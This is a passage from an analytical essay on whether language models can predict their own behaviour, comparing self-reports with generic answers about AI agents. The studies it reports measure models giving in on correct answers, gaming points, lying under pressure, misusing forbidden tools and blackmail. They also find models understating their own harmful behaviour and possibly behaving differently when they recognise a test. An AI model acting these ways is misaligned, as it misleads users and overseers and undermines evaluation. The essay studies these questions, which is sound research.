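| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.117 | 0.178 | +0.043 (−0.052 to +0.138) | +0.029 (−0.089 to +0.148) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.187 | 0.198 | −0.050 (−0.101 to +0.000) | −0.043 (−0.082 to −0.004) |

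Third-person wording alone reduced the absolute gap by about a fifth in the smaller Llama model and in GPT-4.1-mini, and both intervals exclude zero. The gap grew slightly on average in the larger Llama model, but the intervals are too wide to show a change in either direction. That model's simulated answers were already clustered at the extremes. For example, it chose the desirable answer on gay marriage less often than people did, and the third-person wording widened the difference.

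Researchers who survey people on sensitive subjects often promise not to judge their answers. When Chapala and colleagues told models that there were no desirable answers and that nobody would evaluate their responses, GPT-4.1-mini's absolute gap grew by 0.065 instead of shrinking, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.115. Chapala and colleagues suggest that the reassurance may have made the evaluation more noticeable, but they did not test this.

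Silicon sampling resembles Fisher's experiments less than the shared wording suggests. When Fisher changed a question from "you" to other people, the subject changed from the respondent to somebody else. In silicon sampling, "you" and "this respondent" both refer to the same invented person, such as a 43-year-old independent who doesn't attend church. Neither version is meant to measure the model's own attitude.

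Chapala and colleagues also use a different standard of success. They count a wording as better if it brings the simulated answers closer to the human sample's. Even a perfect match might reveal nothing about how the model would answer for itself, let alone how it would act. Their result concerns how accurately a model simulates American survey respondents as a group.

Comparing a model's answers with human answers is an imperfect test even of group accuracy, because the human answers came from direct questions and may contain desirability bias themselves. Suppose that 50% of Americans support a policy, 60% tell an interviewer that they do, and 79% of a model's simulated respondents say the same. The measured gap is 19 points, but the gap from people's real opinion is 29. A wording that brought the model down to 60% would close the measured gap but still overstate real support by 10 points,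 as the human answers do.

The gap may also partly reflect a political leaning, because the desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions. Chapala and colleagues acknowledge that a model with left-leaning defaults would show much the same gap as a model biased toward desirable answers.

They offer three possible explanations for the improvement. Asking in the third person may make the question seem less like an evaluation, or it may reduce the models' tendency to agree with the user. It may also change the task from playing a character to predicting how a certain kind of person would answer. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the last one is right, the new wording made the models better at predicting people's answers without making them more candid.

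### Errors that every simulated respondent shares

If a model's answer about people is mostly a forecast, its value depends on the forecast's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues scored each model on whether it agreed with the human majority and whether it correctly predicted the majority view. The combined score averaged 71.9%, and Mixtral 8x22B scored highest at 82.3%. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median human participant. Claude 3 Opus did as well as only about a third of participants.

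They also treated a model's probability of saying "yes" as a prediction of the share of people who would, and used it to calculate how widely a simulated population would agree on each statement. The resulting scores correlated with the human ones at 0.43 at best, while the human scores had an internal reliability of 0.60. The human participants had an advantage because their own answers determined the majority, but the results held up under an alternative score designed to remove that advantage.

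Most of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Within model families, models ten times larger scored about 8.6 points higher. Models that users preferred on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies, did not score significantly higher.

Some errors are in how much a detail changes the answer. Weeber and colleagues asked people and models to rate a worker's wage on an eleven-point scale from unfairly low to unfairly high. Raising the monthly wage from 4,800 to 13,600 euros moved people's ratings by about three points. The details in the workers' descriptions affected every model's ratings less than people's. But in the hiring survey, a college degree or a candidate's registration as a Republican affected some models' answers more than people's.

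Models may also depend on a few labels. In Chapala and colleagues' study, the distance between GPT-4.1-mini's answers and the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.090 with full profiles, 0.186 without party and ideology, and 0.265 with no profile. Of the eight characteristics, only party and ideology produced substantial differences that resembled those between real groups of respondents. A model that relies on party labels this way may miss much of the variety among, say, Republicans of different ages.

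In a human survey, respondents have different friends, jobs and newspapers, so some of their mistakes about other people cancel out in the average. Simulated respondents have different profiles, but every answer comes from the same model with the same training. Asking it 5,441 times instead of 500 gives a more precise estimate of the model's average answer about Americans, but doesn't bring that estimate closer to what Americans think.

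## What a language model draws on when asked about AI systems in general

A generic question asks a language model about AI assistants or agents in general. This is closer to asking a person about other people than asking the model about "most people" would be, because the model belongs to the group in question. Its own conduct is a small piece of evidence about AI assistants, as a student's decision to wear a sandwich board was about students.

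The theory of false consensus therefore allows a model's own position some weight in a generic answer. But unlike the student, who knew which box he had ticked, a model usually has no record of what it did in other conversations, so it may have no observation of itself to count. The theory alone doesn't show whether the weight is above zero.

### One respondent in many situations

Studies of people compare respondents, for instance by checking whether students who cheat expect more cheating than students who don't. A model is a single respondent, however many times a researcher asks it, so to get a correlation the researcher has to compare its answers across many situations or compare several models.

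Comparing situations is easier but can mislead. Suppose a model abandons correct answers under pressure on 10% of arithmetic questions, 30% of law questions and 50% of philosophy questions, and predicts 5%, 25% and 45%. Its predictions correlate perfectly with its behaviour. But if all other models show the same pattern, any model could have made these predictions from general knowledge about AI.

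It helps to split a model's behaviour in situation i into two parts,

A_i = G_i + U_i

where G_i is the average rate among models and U_i is this model's departure from that average. Predictions can correlate well with A_i by following G_i alone. They contain information about this particular model only if they also follow U_i.

### Asking about the self and about AI agents

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions with their measured behaviour in nine evaluations. The behaviours included demographic bias, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools and blackmail. One evaluation measured only accuracy on exam questions. They tested six small or mid-sized models once each and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro)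 both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries.

Each evaluation had between 7 and 33 scored conditions. In the evaluation about disputed answers, each condition was an exam subject, and the measured rate was how often the model abandoned an answer it had first got right. For the direct question, the model read a description of the situation and estimated in how many of 100 such cases it would do this. The generic question was the same, but about capable AI agents instead of "you". A prediction's score was its correlation with the measured rates across conditions, averaged over models and evaluations. A model that answered 0% every time scored zero, because such answers don't show in which conditions the behaviour is more common.

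| Source of the prediction | Description only | Exact test items shown |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Showing the model the items helped, but asking it about itself rather than about AI systems in general did not. With the items shown, the direct question scored 0.03 lower than the generic one (95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher). A model's behaviour correlated at 0.53 with the average measured behaviour of the other models, which requires no questions.

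Averaging explains much of the 0.35 in the last row, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems that other models have more information about a model than it has about itself. If ten models' answers each correlate at 0.25 with the target's behaviour and at 0.5 with one another, their average will correlate with that behaviour at about 0.34, because their errors partly cancel, as in a poll.

A fairer comparison is to score each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. After excluding constant answers, Blandfort and Pawar found that predictions made with the items shown correlated at 0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The generic answers also correlated more strongly with the answering model's own behaviour, by a similarly small margin.

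Models were no better at using their own records. When a model was given its measured rates in some conditions and predicted the rest, it scored 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record as an outside analyst, scored 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be a better analyst, so the six smaller models also read one another's records. They scored 0.24 on their own records and 0.25 on the others'.

### Was there anything model-specific to find?

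These results would mean little if all models behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliably measured variation that is specific to one model as

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 4% for exam accuracy and 10% for choosing wrong answers for points. Even perfect self-knowledge could hardly beat general knowledge there. It rose to about 97% for breaking company policy as an airline's customer-service agent, but that evaluation had only seven scored conditions. The models also saw only the start of each long interaction, so they may have failed because such interactions are hard to forecast.

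Demographic bias is the most useful test case, because models differed a lot and had access to everything relevant to each decision. The direct and generic questions both scored 0.26 on it. However, after controlling for other models' average behaviour, the direct answers still correlated at 0.15 with the model's own behaviour (interval 0.05 to 0.26). A similar correlation remained for disputed answers. This is the best sign of self-knowledge in the results, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that reads the items well could also predict behaviour that the others' average doesn't capture.

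Models may also recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it. If a model correctly predicts that it would misuse a tool in 20% of ordinary cases but never does so in a test, its honest prediction will count as an error. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in any of the 24 blackmail, leaking and lethal-inaction conditions, so Blandfort and Pawar had no variation to predict and dropped those results. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their controls whether such models are safer or have noticed the test.

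The sample is also small for judging whether larger models know themselves better. On the four text-only evaluations where the comparison was possible, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Blandfort and Pawar specified thirteen outcomes in advance, of which nine held, one held partly and three failed. In one failure, a self-specific advantage seen earlier on exam accuracy and forbidden tools did not reappear in the held-out data.

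### Taking "you" out of the description

In the main experiment, the description addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about AI agents. A model might have imagined itself in the situation and reported the result as a fact about agents in general. This projection would explain why the generic question did so well.

Blandfort and Pawar tested this on the six smaller models by rewriting the description in the third person. With the test items shown, removing "you" from both the description and the question gave a score of 0.38, versus 0.32 for the original direct question. The difference between direct and generic wording was not significant under either description, so the models did not need to be asked about themselves to predict as well as they did.

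When the models had only a description, the wording mattered more. The generic question scored 0.19 after a second-person description but 0.06 after a third-person one, about the same as the direct question's 0.07. The generic question's lead is therefore less secure than the main results suggest. The lead could also arise if models imagined themselves in the situation and then answered more freely because the question was about others. In that case, their answers should have matched their own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, but the advantage was at most 0.07 under any wording.

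### Flattering answers without self-knowledge

Naming the model did reduce how much harmful behaviour it reported. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, direct answers were 15 percentage points lower than generic answers when the models were given only a description, and 9 points lower when they were given the items. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

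Most human surveys can't show which of the two answers is wrong, but here the researchers know the true rates, at least for the tests. The next table gives the models' average error in percentage points when they had only a description. A negative number means they predicted less harmful behaviour than occurred.

| Evaluation | Direct question | Generic question |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in on disputed answers | −8 | +5 |
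| Choosing wrong answers for points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking company policy | −12 | −5 |
| Misusing forbidden tools | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaking and lethal inaction | −33 | −17 |

The direct answers were too low on all six. But on choosing wrong answers for points, they were nearly right on average, and almost the whole gap came from too negative a view of AI agents. Over all nine evaluations, the generic question had a slightly larger average absolute error (27 points against 25). Its errors cancelled out better, which helps in estimating an overall level but not in predicting a particular condition.

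Naming the model raised its predicted exam accuracy by 7 points when it had only a description, so the shift was not merely toward lower numbers. Naming it made little difference on the demographic-bias evaluation, where models predicted which of two applicants a decision would favour and neither answer was clearly more flattering. This resembles Robert Fisher's result with neutral items.

Models thus show desirability bias too, and offering them more privacy mostly failed to remove it. Blandfort and Pawar tried a list experiment, which hides each answer in a count, on the six smaller models, but the estimates did not correlate with behaviour. Promises of anonymity did not change the denials, and randomised response gave a useful signal for only one model. Clearer descriptions could increase the bias. One Gemini model predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring option 75% of the time,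 but 0% once the description called this picking the wrong answer for points.

In this respect the models look more like the self-deceived shopper than like someone managing an impression. When asked what "you" would do, a model often states a rule, such as that it would not do this, and gives a rate of exactly 0%, whereas it more often estimates a frequency when asked about AI agents. With only a second-person description, 72% of the smaller models' direct answers were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their generic ones. A simpler explanation than self-deception may be enough. Developers train models on rules of this kind, so a model may repeat one without concealing any information it has about its behaviour.

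### Stereotype, projection and false consensus

Shared beliefs about AI affect models' answers much as stereotypes affect human answers. On demographic bias, the smaller models' self-reports correlated at 0.74 with one another but at only 0.35 with each model's own behaviour. On forbidden tools, a model's self-reports were 32 points too low on average, and the mean of the other models' self-reports was too low by the same amount. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learned a common picture of AI assistants from text. This picture is S in the formula I = wA + (1 − w)S + b, and it seems to shape what models report about themselves as well as about others.

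The evidence of projection is very weak. The closest result came when the six smaller models saw the exam questions and predicted one another's accuracy by name. A model's predictions about another model correlated more strongly with its own accuracy (0.28) than with the other model's (0.21). Reading a question presumably involves some of the same processing as answering it, so a model that finds a question hard predicts that others will too, as a person stuck on a crossword clue may. But this result came from the earlier data, and the self-specific advantage for exam accuracy shrank from 0.17 there to 0.03 in the held-out data.

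Whether language models show false consensus remains an open question. A direct counterpart to the human finding would be that models that misbehave more also give higher estimates for AI agents in general. The twelve entries come from only nine underlying models, and with nine independent respondents a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The generic answers' slight advantage in fitting the answering model's own behaviour is compatible with either a small w or a w of zero.

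A model might also generalise from a false picture of itself, in which case its generic answers would follow its self-reports rather than its behaviour. When the smaller models were shown the test items, their direct and generic predictions correlated at 0.43 across conditions. That would fit this explanation, but it would fit equally well if the models based both predictions on the same reading of the items.

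It is also unclear how far models treat the generic question as one about themselves, as managers may do with a question about "firms like yours". If they did so fully, both wordings should produce the same bias, and they don't. A partial effect is harder to rule out, because even the generic answers understated the misuse of forbidden tools by 35 points. This could be leftover desirability bias, or the models may lack information about how often agents use forbidden tools as pressure builds over a long task.

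### Evidence that models know something about themselves

The best-known opposing evidence comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They trained models to predict simple properties of their own replies, such as the second character or whether the reply would favour wealth. They then trained a different model to predict the first model's replies, using the same facts about its behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's.

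Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without including any questions about that behaviour in the training. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour would not be expected to match the new behaviour more often.

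The comparison between models is open to another explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that models may predict themselves better than other models do simply because their training data or learning tendencies differ. GPT-4o may have trouble learning Llama's habits even if Llama has no special access to them. Testing each pair in both directions rules out a difference in capability as the explanation, but not a difference in training data or learning tendencies. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar test in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge claims about their own behaviour. Neither was better at judging claims about itself than the other model was after the same training, although both are small models.

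Even if models can predict themselves better than other models can, this advantage seems limited to short replies. Binder and colleagues found no advantage when models predicted whether they would give in to a user's challenge. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama 3.3 70B the same kind of training, and its accuracy on single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A model may be able to work out its next reply internally without having any estimate of how often it does something over many conversations.

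Training can put model-specific content into self-descriptions in other ways. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes research in which models trained on examples of insecure code could describe their own code as insecure, although nobody had trained them to do so. This is good evidence that a self-description need not be generic. It doesn't show whether such a model would also describe AI assistants in general as writing insecure code.

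### Do stated preferences predict actions?

Other evidence comes from what models say they like. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models send Bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error. The researchers counted how often each model tried each recipient before giving up, and compared this with how much the model said it liked a donation to that recipient. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results are impressive because they compare the models' answers with their behaviour rather than with other questionnaire answers.

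But these correlations could arise from preferences that most models share. Claude's ratings would have to predict its persistence better than GPT-5.5's ratings do to show something about Claude in particular. Blandfort and Pawar make a similar criticism of earlier studies, including Slama, Souly and colleagues' *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They say these studies found that stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings, but lacked a baseline that does not consult the model.

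Language models could plausibly share preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking of outcomes for each of seven models predicted about 94% of that model's choices between held-out pairs. The blog post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which discusses research of this kind, reports that preferences were generally similar across models. A ranking can therefore predict a model's choices well without distinguishing that model from others.

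The format of the questions also affects how well preferences seem to predict choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with what they chose in written dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could call two values equal or say the choice depended on context in the abstract questions. When models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to zero or below, because few clear choices remained.

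*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports a more promising result for judgments about the world. The most capable models' probability estimates and decisions predicted each other well, even across different subjects and wordings, accounting for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. But these estimates are about the world rather than the model itself, and a model can act consistently on them without being able to say how often it would give in to pressure.

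### What would make a generic answer informative

A generic answer can predict a model's behaviour simply because the model is typical. In that case, a researcher could learn as much by asking another model. To find out whether the answer reveals anything further, she can subtract the other models' average answer. If all models share the same S and b, the formula gives

I − Ī = w(A − Ā)

where the bars mark the other models' averages. Suppose a model gives in to users 60% of the time, while the others do so 40% of the time on average. With w at 0.3, its generic answer should be 6 points higher than theirs. That is a small difference to detect in one situation, but over many situations it would show that w is above zero.

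The assumption of a shared S could fail if one model's training text contains more about its own earlier versions than about its competitors. Its picture of "AI assistants" would then resemble itself, and its generic answers would be informative about it even if w were zero. Similarly, people who describe their friends accurately also reveal something about themselves if their friends resemble them.

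An experiment could test whether a model's answers about AI assistants in general reflect its own behaviour or what it has learned about AI. Researchers could train one copy of a model to give in to users more often, and have a second copy read that another assistant gives in more often, without changing the second copy's behaviour. They could then ask both copies how often AI assistants give in to users. If both estimates rose by the same amount, the answers would reflect what the copies had learned about AI. A larger rise in the first copy would be evidence that its own behaviour had affected its answer, provided that both copies had equally good information about the behaviour.
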